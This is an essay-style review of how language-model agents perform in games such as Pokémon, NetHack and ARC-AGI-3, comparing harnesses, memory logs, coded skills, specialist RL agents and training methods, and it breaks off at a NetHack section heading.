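Epoch AI tested whether models learn from losing a game, as people usually do, using Earthborne Rangers, a card game about exploring a wilderness. People take two to four hours to play through the part used in the test. The models received the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and played 10 or 30 times in a row. The researchers told them to aim for the best possible score over the last fifth of the playthroughs and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes.

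Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no improvement over 30 playthroughs. They could carry only their notes from one playthrough to the next. All three stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21.

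## Language models against specialists and human players in the same game

Test suites such as BALROG test every language model under the same conditions, but they usually compare the models with people and trained agents using results from other studies with different rules. The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, put all three in the same game. More than 100 teams took part, and Karten and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The two tracks were competitive Pokémon battles and a race through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*.

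The organisers had a stake in both approaches because they had built Metamon, a reinforcement-learning system for battling, and PokéChamp, which uses a language model. They gave entrants both systems as starting points.

### Battling with hidden information

In a competitive battle, each player brings six Pokémon and has one on the field at a time. On every turn, both players simultaneously choose to use one of four moves or switch to a teammate. Each player has only about nine options, but chance affects what each move does, and neither player knows exactly what the other has brought. Players learn an opponent's moves only as they are used, so good players have to guess the rest. For example, if a Pokémon commonly carries one of two moves but rarely both, seeing one makes the other unlikely.

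A battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns, far shorter than a Pokémon adventure, but the opponent tries to exploit every mistake. The competition used two sets of rules, based on the first and ninth generations of the games. Under the first-generation rules, players see each member of the opponent's team only when it appears. Under the ninth-generation rules, they see the team's members in advance, but there are vastly more possible combinations of creatures, moves and items.

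Metamon learned to battle from people. The website Pokémon Showdown has records of battles going back more than a decade, but they show what a spectator saw, not what each player knew. Grigsby and colleagues reconstructed each player's view, using what the battle later revealed and statistics about popular teams. They obtained about 950,000 sequences of decisions from 475,000 battles, and trained networks of up to 200 million parameters on them. For a choice *a* after a battle history *h*, the main part of the quantity that training reduces is:

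−*w*(*h*, *a*) log π(*a* | *h*)

If the weight *w* is always 1, the network imitates people, including their mistakes. The researchers also trained a second output to estimate how well each choice would turn out, and used these estimates to give bad choices less weight or none. The finished agent doesn't search ahead. It sees only the opponent's active Pokémon on each turn, so it has to remember the rest of the team.

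Trained on human battles alone, the largest RL agent had a 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent on the site, depending on the generation. The researchers then had their agents play one another, added these battles to the data and trained again, which raised the range to 64% to 80%. The best human players score between 74% and 90%. The researchers deliberately used unrealistic teams in the added battles so that the network would not learn to predict that human opponents would play as it did. When they tried realistic teams, the agent became much better at beating itself but improved only inconsistently against people.

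Specialists can also start playing badly in long games. Grigsby and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes began making nonsensical decisions late in a long battle, particularly against rare teams or unusual strategies.

PokéChamp adds a search to a language model that has had no special training. Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, based it on minimax, the classic method of chess programs. The program assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and picks the action whose worst outcome is best. Looking one turn ahead, it chooses:

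*â* = arg max over *a* of min over *b* of E[*V*(*x*′)]

Here *a* is the player's action, *b* is the opponent's reply, *x*′ is the situation that follows, and *V* is an estimate of how good that situation is. E is an average over chance. A battle has far too many possibilities to search in full, so the language model suggests a few actions, predicts likely replies and supplies *V*. Ordinary code calculates the damage and adds some more candidate actions.

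With GPT-4o, PokéChamp won 84% of its games against Abyssal, a hand-written bot. An earlier harness, PokéLLMon, also using GPT-4o, won 40% against the same bot. A program that used PokéChamp's damage calculation without a language model won 44%. Both the language model and the search seem to have contributed a good deal to PokéChamp's win rate, though some of these figures may be based on as few as 25 games.

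The results against people are harder to interpret. PokéChamp lost about a third of its games on the public site by running out of time and won 76% of the rest, so it won about half overall. The claim that it ranks among the top 10% to 30% of players depends on a projected rating that excludes the losses on time. People who knew they were playing it could also exploit its tendency to switch Pokémon too often.

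### How the two approaches compared

The competition ranked agents with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and sets the probability that it beats agent *j* to:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*))

Two equally strong agents each have a 50% chance of winning, and an advantage of 1 in strength gives the stronger agent about a 73% chance. The organisers fitted the strengths to each agent's full history of games. Elo ratings, by contrast, change after every game and give recent results more influence, which makes sense for a person who is improving but adds noise for a program that stays the same.

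They also reported GXE, an estimate of a player's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In the ninth-generation game, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a GXE of 91% against other language-model agents, while the best Metamon agent had 71% against people. Because GXE depends on who the opponents are, these figures can't be compared and don't show that Gemini was the stronger player.

The competition's final tournament had eight places under each of two sets of rules. Teams that had built on the organisers' RL agents took 13 of the 16 places. An independently trained RL agent took one, and FoulPlay, a search program with extensive hand-written Pokémon knowledge, took the other two. No entry that relied mainly on a language model's reasoning qualified.

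FoulPlay won the ninth-generation final by 50 games to 14. It searches promising lines ten or more turns ahead and works out what the opponent is hiding from clues such as the damage an attack does, which narrows down the opponent's statistics. PA-Agent, which extended Metamon, won the first-generation final 50–28. Its developers started with human battles as training data and gradually replaced them with games between agents, until human battles made up 10% of the data.

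The margin in playing strength under these rules was real, but it partly reflects speed, because language-model agents often ran out of time or switched to a cruder method to avoid it. The organisers have since opened a separate leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time. The 13 places also partly reflect how strong the free RL agents already were.

More time would not fix everything. Weaker models tended to follow one small mistake with several more, and lost games they could still have won. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, got stuck recalculating damage and checking basic facts such as how well water attacks work against fire, and more time might have made that worse.

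Another competition, the Orak Game Agent Challenge 2025, tried to make sure that language models did the playing by giving a score of zero in any game where an entry hardly used its model. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* shows that even the six winning teams had four individual scores set to zero for this reason. Their best score in *Pokémon Red* was 0.286 out of 1.

### The race to the first gym in *Emerald*

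The second track timed agents from the start of *Pokémon Emerald* to victory over the first gym leader, with 15 milestones along the way. The game kept running while the agent was thinking, unlike on the livestreams. Agents received the screen and some information about their Pokémon team, but the standard interface didn't reveal puzzles, moving obstacles or the contents of their bag. Only six of the 22 teams with valid entries completed the track.

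| Player | Method | Time (hours:minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | – | About 0:18:00 |
| Heatz, first place | Networks trained from scripts that a language model wrote | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second place | RL | 1:14:43 |
| Average human players | – | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys, third place | Language model with a pathfinder | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest, fifth place | Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools and a guidebook | 2:04:29 |
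| Organisers' harness | Gemini 3 Flash | About 2:24:00 on average |
| Organisers' harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6:25:00 to 20:45:00 |
| Language models without a harness | – | Almost no progress |

The organisers' harness planned routes, stored facts and used separate copies of the model to fight battles, work out why the agent was stuck and check whether it had completed a goal. General-purpose coding harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, did worse with the same kinds of model. Agents using them often misjudged their progress in the game. Even with the organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash was about 1.8 times slower than an average person.

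But the best language-model entry, Anthonys, was only about seven minutes slower than average players. It relied on a programmer's work for much of its navigation. Anthonys divided the route into seven phases, each with its own instructions, and used ordinary code to find paths across a map taken from the game's memory.

The winning entry, by Junik Bae, used a language model to build a specialist. Bae called the method Scripted Policy Distillation. It has three stages:

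1. The language model divides the route into smaller goals and writes a test for each one, so that a program can tell when the agent has reached it.
2. For each goal, the model writes a script that plays the game. If the script fails, the model reads a short log of what happened and revises the script or the goal. A script can also ask a small vision model about the screen.
3. Once all the scripts work reliably, neural networks learn to copy them, and then improve through RL. During this practice, the agent takes the script's action up to 10% of the time, and this share gradually falls to zero.

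The networks found faster routes than the scripts had used, skipping unnecessary battles and moving through menus more quickly. They also ran much faster than a language model that has to reason before each action. The language model had already found a way to complete the route and RL made it faster, so Heatz's victory was not simply a win for RL over language models.

Hamburg PokéRunners used only RL. Their agent received its coordinates and a list of 38 milestones, marked as reached or not, which served as its memory, much as the event flags did for the network that finished *Pokémon Red*. The team rewarded progress but found that penalties, such as one for each step, made the agent play safe and stop advancing. They also trained several small networks for different parts of the route and joined them.

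Both top teams could practise on the route they would be tested on, so their times don't measure how well the same networks would do in the next town.

Ranking by steps instead of time gives a different order. Deepest needed 649 steps, the fewest of any team, while Heatz needed 1,608. But Deepest averaged 11.5 seconds per step, compared with 1.5 for Heatz, partly because one step could cover a whole path and partly because the model's reasoning took time.

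Deepest also had a guidebook that specified where to go next and which starting creature to choose, along with pictures of important buildings. However, it had no hidden map data, and its pathfinder used only the tiles Deepest had already seen.

### Whether battling measures something different

Karten and colleagues also compared battling skill with scores on 49 standard benchmarks and concluded that it was "nearly orthogonal" to them, or almost unrelated, though their figures show a closer relationship than that phrase suggests. If the two are almost unrelated, strong results in coding and mathematics would be a poor guide to how well a model battles, which would help to explain the reverse transfer gap.

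The comparison relies on BenchPress, a collection of published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, arranged the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They found that just two numbers per model could predict most of its results. In simplified form, the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

score ≈ *c_b* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

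Here *c_b* is the average score on the benchmark, the two *u* values describe the model, and the two *v* values describe how strongly the benchmark depends on each *u*. The first *u* roughly measures general ability. The second separates models that do relatively well at coding and long documents from those that do relatively well at competition mathematics and web search. The full method predicted hidden scores with a typical error of 4.6 percentage points.

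Karten and colleagues took an earlier version of this table, with 83 models, and added GXE scores for the 16 models that also appeared in their battles. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two tests rank the models. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring minus signs, the average correlation between GXE and the standard benchmarks was 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. The two factors that explained 91% of the variation in standard benchmarks explained only 27% of the variation in GXE.

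An average of 0.45 is a moderate relationship. If battling were unrelated to the other tests, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.2 with 16 models. A single correlation of 0.45 from 16 models is also very uncertain, compatible with true values from about zero to nearly 0.8. Many of the comparisons probably used even fewer models, because most of the table is empty. Even the larger version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos published, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, has scores in only 23.3% of its cells.

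The comparison between 91% and 27% isn't quite fair, because the two factors came from the standard benchmarks and were bound to fit those better than a new test. A more informative comparison would leave out one standard benchmark at a time and measure how well the others explain it, using the same 16 models.

The battle ratings also have problems. Based on the costs that Karten and colleagues report, MiniMax M2.5 played only about 11 games with the longer timer, and Kimi K2.5 about 18. If MiniMax's 52% rating comes from those games, it could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more, and noise of this kind makes any correlation look weaker. Qwen3.5 Plus, which did badly, wrote an average of eight tokens per turn, so it evidently wasn't reasoning in writing before it acted. Its published scores on other tests may well come from a setting where it does reason first.

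Some of the surprises in the ranking may still be real. Kimi K2.5 wrote about 4,500 tokens per turn but had a GXE of only 42%, well below the 60% of Grok-3 Mini, an older and smaller model. However, the top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, are also among the strongest on general tests. The analysis gives good reason not to predict a model's battling rank from its other scores, but it doesn't establish that battling depends on a separate ability.

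### Playing fast, and editing a finished run

By mid-2026, the strongest models could finish entire Pokémon games, so testing whether they could reach the first badge no longer told them apart. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Patronus AI and the University of Washington, instead measures how many frames of game time a player takes to reach a goal. The Game Boy shows about 60 frames per second.

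In *Pokémon Blue*, Claude Opus 5 won the first badge after 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while Kimi K3 got stuck much earlier. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or just over 11 minutes, so Opus 5 took about four times as long and Grok nearly 12 times as long. All three models that won the badge would have received the same score on a test that measured only completion.

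A world record is a demanding standard, since average players in the *Emerald* race took about 4.6 times as long as the top speedrunner. The games and timing methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Opus 5's pace may not be far from an ordinary player's. Two defeats also sent it back to a healing station, so some of the time it lost had little to do with expert technique.

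SpeedrunBench also lets agents work offline. The agent writes or edits the complete sequence of button presses for a run, instead of looking at the screen and choosing one action at a time. The software plays the sequence and reports either the frame at which the run reached the goal or that it failed. The agent then tries again, usually for 200 turns, and keeps its best result. In one version it starts with someone else's run, and in another it must find a route from scratch.

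Kimi K3, which never reached the badge when playing live, did best at improving Opus 5's run. It cut the time by 24.4%, to about 121,000 frames, largely by avoiding one of the two defeats. A model can therefore play poorly live and still be good at finding what went wrong in a finished run. Offline editing removes the need to understand images and allows many attempts from the same starting point, and it is unclear which of these changes helped Kimi most. Even its improved run was three times as long as the human record.

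Models did much better in simpler games. On one level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, eleven models were given an example run of 9,498 frames to improve, and none got it below 8,412. Without the example, eight of them found their own route and finished in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. The slow example seems to have led them to make only small changes to a bad route. The other three never found a route themselves, so they could finish the level only with the example.

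The number of attempts mattered more than the choice of model. When GLM 5.2 could test up to 200 sequences per turn, it came close to the human record of 37.6 seconds on the first level of Super Mario Land. Testing this many sequences is much closer to how RL agents learn. But finding a fast sequence this way is different from playing well on the first try, because the final sequence only has to work in a game that behaves identically every time.

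Improving an expert run was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 200 turns on an 18,834-frame run through all of Super Mario Bros. and shortened it by three frames. The original run dates from 2003, and people have since beaten it.

The researchers also compared *Pokémon* with Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous open-source game, to see how much the models depended on what they had read. The best improvement in Tuxemon was only 5.9%, and four of the eleven models never produced a sequence that reached the gym, even though they had been given one that did. The smaller improvement is weak evidence that familiarity matters, because the Pokémon run contained two obvious defeats to remove, while the Tuxemon run followed a scripted route. The four failures are harder to explain by this difference between the runs, since every model reached the badge in Pokémon at least once.

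## Experiments that change the tools and memory around the model

To find out how much the harness matters, a few groups in 2026 kept the model fixed and changed only what it could look up, which commands it could give, or how much of its earlier work it kept between turns.

### A complete log, searched with code

An agent that keeps notes has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. Opus 4.6 deleted its note about the switches in Victory Road while it still needed the note. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this decision by using a harness that records everything, and the agent later searches the record for what it needs.

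A turn works like this:

1. For each action, the harness adds an entry to a text file. The entry contains the action, the agent's short plan, the state of the game afterwards, and labels such as the level and score.
2. The model looks at the end of the file to see what has just happened. If it needs something older, it runs a text search or writes a short Python program, for example to list every action that raised the score.
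3. The model submits a batch of actions. In NetHack a batch can contain up to 30, but the harness stops it early if the character loses health, changes level or meets a new monster.
4. The game carries out the actions, and the harness adds the results to the log.

The harness never summarises or deletes anything. Some logs grew to 320,000 lines, far too long for a context window, but the model reads only a small part of the log on any turn.

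For comparison, the researchers ran the same models with the same tools but no log. These agents received the current state of the game and could save any notes and programs, so they were much better equipped than agents in BALROG's standard harness.

### Five games in the same dungeon

On NetHack, each agent played five games in a row, and the log carried over from one game to the next. Fox and colleagues took the best BALROG progression score from each series of five and averaged these scores over 10 series for GPT-5.6 and 15 for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, while Kimi K3 averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it.

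However, all five games in a series used the same random seed, and the prompt told the agent so. An agent that remembers where the stairs were, or what killed it last time, has a large advantage in the next game. In ordinary NetHack this knowledge would be worthless, because every new game has a different dungeon. The agents may also have learned general lessons about survival from the log. This experiment can't separate the two effects, but one that kept the log and changed the dungeon each game would.

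The log made only a modest difference in the first game of each series, which is a better guide to ordinary play because the agent has no earlier games to look up.

The averages also use each agent's best score so far, which can't fall as it plays more games. Even an agent that learned nothing would tend to have a higher best score after five games than after one. This doesn't explain the gap between the agents, since both had five tries. The individual series also suggest that the log helped agents improve. Several series with the log began with one or two games below 5% and later reached 20% to 40%, while most series without it stayed low. With Kimi, the highest score in any series rose from 12.6% to 37.9% over the fourth and fifth games.

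The best first game with the log scored 25.7%, and the best game in any series scored 40.8%. Fox and colleagues compare these scores with 20.61%, the best NetHack score released for GPT-6 Astra on the BALROG leaderboard. The leaderboard score was the best of five independent games, while 25.7% was the best of at least ten first games, so there were more chances for a lucky high score with the log. The agent that scored 40.8% could also look up its earlier attempts at the same dungeon.

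The prompt may also have helped, because it warned both agents against mistakes that had ended many of the 2024 BALROG games, such as climbing the first staircase and eating rotten food. The warnings don't affect the comparison between the two agents, but they make it harder to compare either agent's results with those from other harnesses.

Glyphbox, a NetHack harness described on the blog Vaguely Aligned, manages memory differently. It hides older observations, keeps a sliding window of recent history and has the model write explicit notes. It also gives the model high-level commands that find routes and explore automatically. The best of its 37 games with GPT-5.2 scored 12.56%. Because Glyphbox used an older model, the lower score doesn't show that its approach to memory is worse.

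### Which tools made the log useful

Fox and colleagues tested the parts of their harness separately on ARC-AGI-3, the set of short, unfamiliar games with no instructions. Each game is a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares, which the agent receives as text. Apart from a cap for unusually fast play, an agent's score on a level is:

score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the number a fairly efficient human tester took. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the tester earns only 1%, so an agent can finish some levels and still have a total score near zero.

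GPT-5.5 obtained these scores on the 25 public games:

| Log | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Complete | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Complete | Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Complete | All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |
| None | All tools | 24.0% |

A complete log helped little by itself. When GPT-5.5 could only read the log, it did about as well as when it had every tool and no log. Python added the most, 11.1 points, while the tools for writing notes added only 2.9.

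The agent with the log also gained little from its own notes. When the researchers wiped its files after every call, its score changed from 41.2% to 40.7%, while the agent without a log fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. They also made the harness summarise the model's history sooner, at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000. The agent with the log scored 44.3%, no worse than before, but the agent without it scored steadily lower as the limit was reduced. A larger context window would probably do little for an agent that can already search its whole history.

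The log helped most when the current screen didn't reveal how the game worked. In one game, the player can rewind time, which creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path and can hold a switch open. To plan around the ghost, an agent has to know exactly where it went earlier. In games where the screen showed nearly everything, both agents did well.

### Agents that wrote their own simulators

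Besides searching, the agents could use Python to simulate a game. In a maze game where each move affects two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that predicted where both blocks would go, without being told to write a simulator. It then ran breadth-first search on the program to find routes of more than 50 moves. It completed the game with a full score in all five runs, compared with an average score of 34.2% without the log.

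In another game, Fable 5 used the log to check the rules it had inferred. It wrote a simulator, replayed all its recorded actions in it, and compared the predicted screens with the real ones. Where they differed, it corrected the faulty rule.

This helps with the kind of false belief that caused long delays in Pokémon. A model may never check its notes, but a simulator with a false rule will eventually predict the wrong screen. The check works especially well in ARC-AGI-3, where the agent receives the exact grid and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. It would be harder in NetHack, where chance affects most fights, or in Pokémon played from screenshots, where the model may misread the screen it is trying to predict.

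Some harnesses include explicit instructions for the model to build a simulator. One of them, WorldModeler, has a prompt of about 600 lines, helper scripts and two extra agents, while PRO-LONG's prompt has about 30 lines. With GPT-5.5, WorldModeler scored 45.1% to PRO-LONG's 41.2%, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. The detailed instructions evidently improved the score only slightly, if at all, since WorldModeler's score comes from a single playthrough of each game.

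ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also watched GPT-6 Astra play with PRO-LONG. In a maze with guards, the model began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against the screen. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models who argues that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called Astra's use of them impressive and vindicating. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks outside games.

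Much smaller models can also benefit from writing code. The company Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, for work up to the end of June 2026, with a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the full competition with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Entrants could prepare their systems specifically for these games, so the result is better evidence for the method than for the general ability of small models.

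### Coded skills in NetHack

PRO-LONG changes what a model can remember, but the model still has to choose every command itself. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* tested language models that were given 78 skills from CodeHack, a library the researchers wrote for NetHack. Each skill is a Python routine that carries out many primitive actions, or single game commands, so the model doesn't have to choose each one.

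If the model chooses "explore", for example, the routine checks a stored map, picks a destination and moves the character there one step at a time. It stops when it has finished, the character loses health, or a hostile monster comes within reach. The model then chooses the next skill. Other skills make the character fight, open doors, put on armour, eat or pray.

The study compared three sets of allowed actions: primitive actions only, skills only, or both. The prompt format and the software that tracked the map and inventory were the same in every condition, and the models had no training on the task. These are the averages across 14 models:

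| | Primitive actions | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression score | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%. GPT-5 accounted for more than 80% of the total cost with primitive actions, but the cost of the other 13 models still fell by about 83%. Two small Gemma models from Google, however, used more tokens with skills than without.

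GPT-5 made the most progress. With skills, it reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games, compared with 3% when it had only primitive actions. Its cost per game fell from $50.41 to $6.44. Its average progression score was still only 4.64%, because NetHack's early levels count for little on BALROG's scale.

Primitive actions are difficult partly because a single move can take several commands. To throw a javelin, a player enters the throw command, then the javelin's inventory letter, then a direction. A model with primitive actions has to get all three right in separate turns. Skills also let a short memory cover more of the game. The models had access to only their five most recent turns and two most recent observations. Five primitive actions might take a character five squares along a corridor, while five skills might take it through several rooms and a fight.

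The largest benefit probably comes from navigation. When the researchers removed one group of skills at a time from Gemma 4 31B, losing the skills for exploring, searching and using stairs lowered its performance most. In small MiniHack tests, GPT-5 with skills had almost perfect results in three mazes of rooms and corridors, where it only had to find the exit. Skills also raised its success rate from 28% to 97% in a task that required finding a deadly wand and using it on a monster. On the hardest quest, the rate rose from zero to only 25%, so the skills didn't solve problems that needed a long sequence of different steps.

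The skills contain a good deal of human expertise. The researchers drew on their knowledge of NetHack, tested the skills with people and GPT-5, and fixed those that failed. The result resembles a hand-written bot such as AutoAscend, except that a language model decides which skill to run. The model clearly contributes something, since GPT-5 reached 4.64% and the small Gemma 3 4B only 0.23% with the same skills. A baseline program that picked skills at random or in a simple fixed order would help show how much.

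No skill library can cover everything in NetHack, so a model sometimes needs primitive actions as well. In one game, GPT-5 wandered into a vault, where a guard demanded that it drop its gold. The library had no skill for this, and GPT-5 opened and cancelled unrelated menus, tried to explore and moved back and forth before it used primitive actions to drop all 650 gold pieces. It then followed the corridor out and went back to using skills.

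A model with both skills and primitive actions has to choose between them, and weaker models often chose badly. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.89% with skills alone but only 0.13% when it also had primitive actions. On average, though, models with both made 95% as much progress as they did with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost. They also generally coped better when the researchers removed some of the skills.

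### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier work

A change of harness that added no knowledge of the games raised GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between turns, it carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible reply. Models like Astra also reason at length in hidden text before they reply, and this harness discards that text. If the model works out a ten-move plan but writes down only the first move, it has to work out the rest again. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI offers to its customers. It passes the hidden reasoning back to the model on the next turn and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

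The two famous scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published results for six settings, all on games that it keeps from the public:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

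The gap is therefore 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation once, so the small differences within the right-hand column mean little. Scores with the standard harness vary much more, from 17.5% to 62.7%. Once Astra could keep its earlier work, the amount of reasoning it did on each turn made little difference to its score.

With reasoning turned off (bottom row), the model should have had little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that keeping hidden reasoning doesn't fully explain the improvement. The Provider Adapter also preserves more of the conversation, which may account for much of the gain. Because the adapter makes both changes at once, these results can't show how much each contributed.

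Keeping the earlier work also cut the cost of running the model at the maximum setting from $26,098 to $17,332. In the games Astra solved under both conditions, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was more than three times as fast, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *FireRed*. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score. Sol now finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

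OpenAI has an interest in a test setup that suits its models, but the benchmark's organisers largely accepted the point. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objected to harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. The Decoder reported that he considered general settings fair if they were available to all of a company's customers and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He also warned that different companies' models might then no longer compete on equal terms. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately. According to Faisal, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter by December 2026.

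### Does a harness reveal ability or supply it?

People disagree about what to conclude from such large effects. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed Astra's score to the software around the model, while OpenAI argued in effect that the standard harness had hidden what its model could do.

The case that harnesses supply ability is strongest when they are designed for a particular game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that a harness developed at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. Researchers built the early harnesses while working with three of the public games, and these harnesses did not reliably help with the rest. ARC Prize concluded that such results partly measure the intelligence of the engineers who build the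 harnesses.

The same example also supports the other view. Opus 4.6 could evidently understand the grid and play the first game well, although it had originally scored 0%. A stronger model, Fable 5, made progress on the second game with a general harness, PRO-LONG. Fable 5 averaged 97.4% across the 25 public games, counting the better of up to two attempts at each. The other 24 games could have contributed at most 96 points to that average, so it must have scored at least a third of the available marks on the second game, where Opus 4.6 had failed. Fable 5 also had a larger action budget, which may explain part of the improvement.

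A harness can reveal ability the model already has or supply ability it lacks, depending mostly on what the harness contains. CodeHack's exploration skill finds the route for the model, so a good score with it is weak evidence that the model can navigate. PRO-LONG's log contains only what the agent has already seen and done, and the agent has to work out what to look for. The Provider Adapter only gives the model back its own earlier conclusions, and Astra needed nothing more to solve these games, which suggests it already had the ability.

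ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, so a model with PRO-LONG has tools that they lacked. ARC Prize treats that model's score as the combined result of the model and its tools. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. In that respect, the standard harness puts a model at a disadvantage compared with the testers, and the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they played under.

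A model without a harness still lacks a lasting memory, which the log supplies. Models differ in how well they can use that memory. With much the same setup in NetHack, GPT-5.6 averaged more than twice Kimi's score, although the two also ran in different coding software.

The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. It predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will become part of models too. So a test that forbids a technique may, a year later, be testing models that have it built in.

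For this reason, official scores from early 2026 need particular care. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 24.0% with ordinary coding tools and 41.2% with the log as well. The official score comes from hidden games, and the other two come from public ones. ARC Prize at first described the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the hidden set used for the official scores. If the current policy is right, the choice of games can't explain why the official score was lower.

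## Experiments that train language models on games

A better harness does not change the model's weights, so the model still lacks the practice that a specialised agent has had. Several groups have given language models some of that practice by training them on games. Most of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, because training requires playing the same games many thousands of times, and larger models are slower and cost more to run.

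### How the training works

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, trained Google's Gemma 2 models with a fairly typical loop:

1. The model receives instructions, the possible actions, and its recent actions and rewards.
2. It writes a short piece of reasoning that ends with an action.
3. Software finds the action in the text and carries it out. If there is no valid action, the software makes a random move and subtracts 5 from the reward.
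4. After a batch of attempts, training makes the text that led to higher rewards more likely.

This is PPO, the method behind the network that finished *Pokémon Red*, with one addition. For a piece of text *z* written in a situation *c*, training raises the average value of:

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ)*A*) − β*D*

Here ρ is the new probability of *z* given *c*, divided by the old one, and *A* is how much better the result was than expected. Clipping ρ to a narrow range around 1 keeps each change small. The added term *D* measures how far the model has drifted from its original version, and the weight β sets the penalty for this, which helps the model keep its other abilities. Because the reward applies to the reasoning as well as the action, training can change both how the model reasons about a game and which buttons it presses.

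### Knowing the right button and pressing another

Schmied and colleagues used a bandit task, which is much simpler than a video game, to measure the knowing-doing gap more precisely than BALROG's questionnaire could. The model has 50 presses to divide among several buttons with different average rewards, and it has to balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one it has found.

A standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) solves this well. It adds a bonus to each button's average reward, larger for buttons that the player has tried less, and picks the highest total. The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write out this rule, calculate the totals and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. But in 64% of those cases, it pressed the best button among those it had already tried instead. (The paper also gives this figure as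 58%, which appears to be the share of all presses.)

In each of these errors, the model worked out that it should press an untried button and then pressed one it had already tried. The right button must have been untried, because otherwise it would also have been the best of the tried buttons, and pressing that one would have been correct. This failure is narrower than the knowing-doing gap in general, and it may not explain why a model eats rotten food in NetHack.

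The researchers then trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions. Both lost less reward to poor choices. The smaller model had tried roughly 40% of the ten buttons, and training raised that share by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised it further, to about 70%. Exploration was still worse than UCB's, but a model trained to copy examples of UCB did about as well as UCB itself, so even a small model could evidently carry out a good strategy that it hadn't found through reward.

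The researchers measured the gap in the largest model but trained the two smaller ones, so these results are only indirect evidence that training closes the gap. Training also helped in tic-tac-toe, where moves change the board. The 2-billion-parameter model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing. It needed a list of the legal moves to play this well.

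### Practice in NetHack

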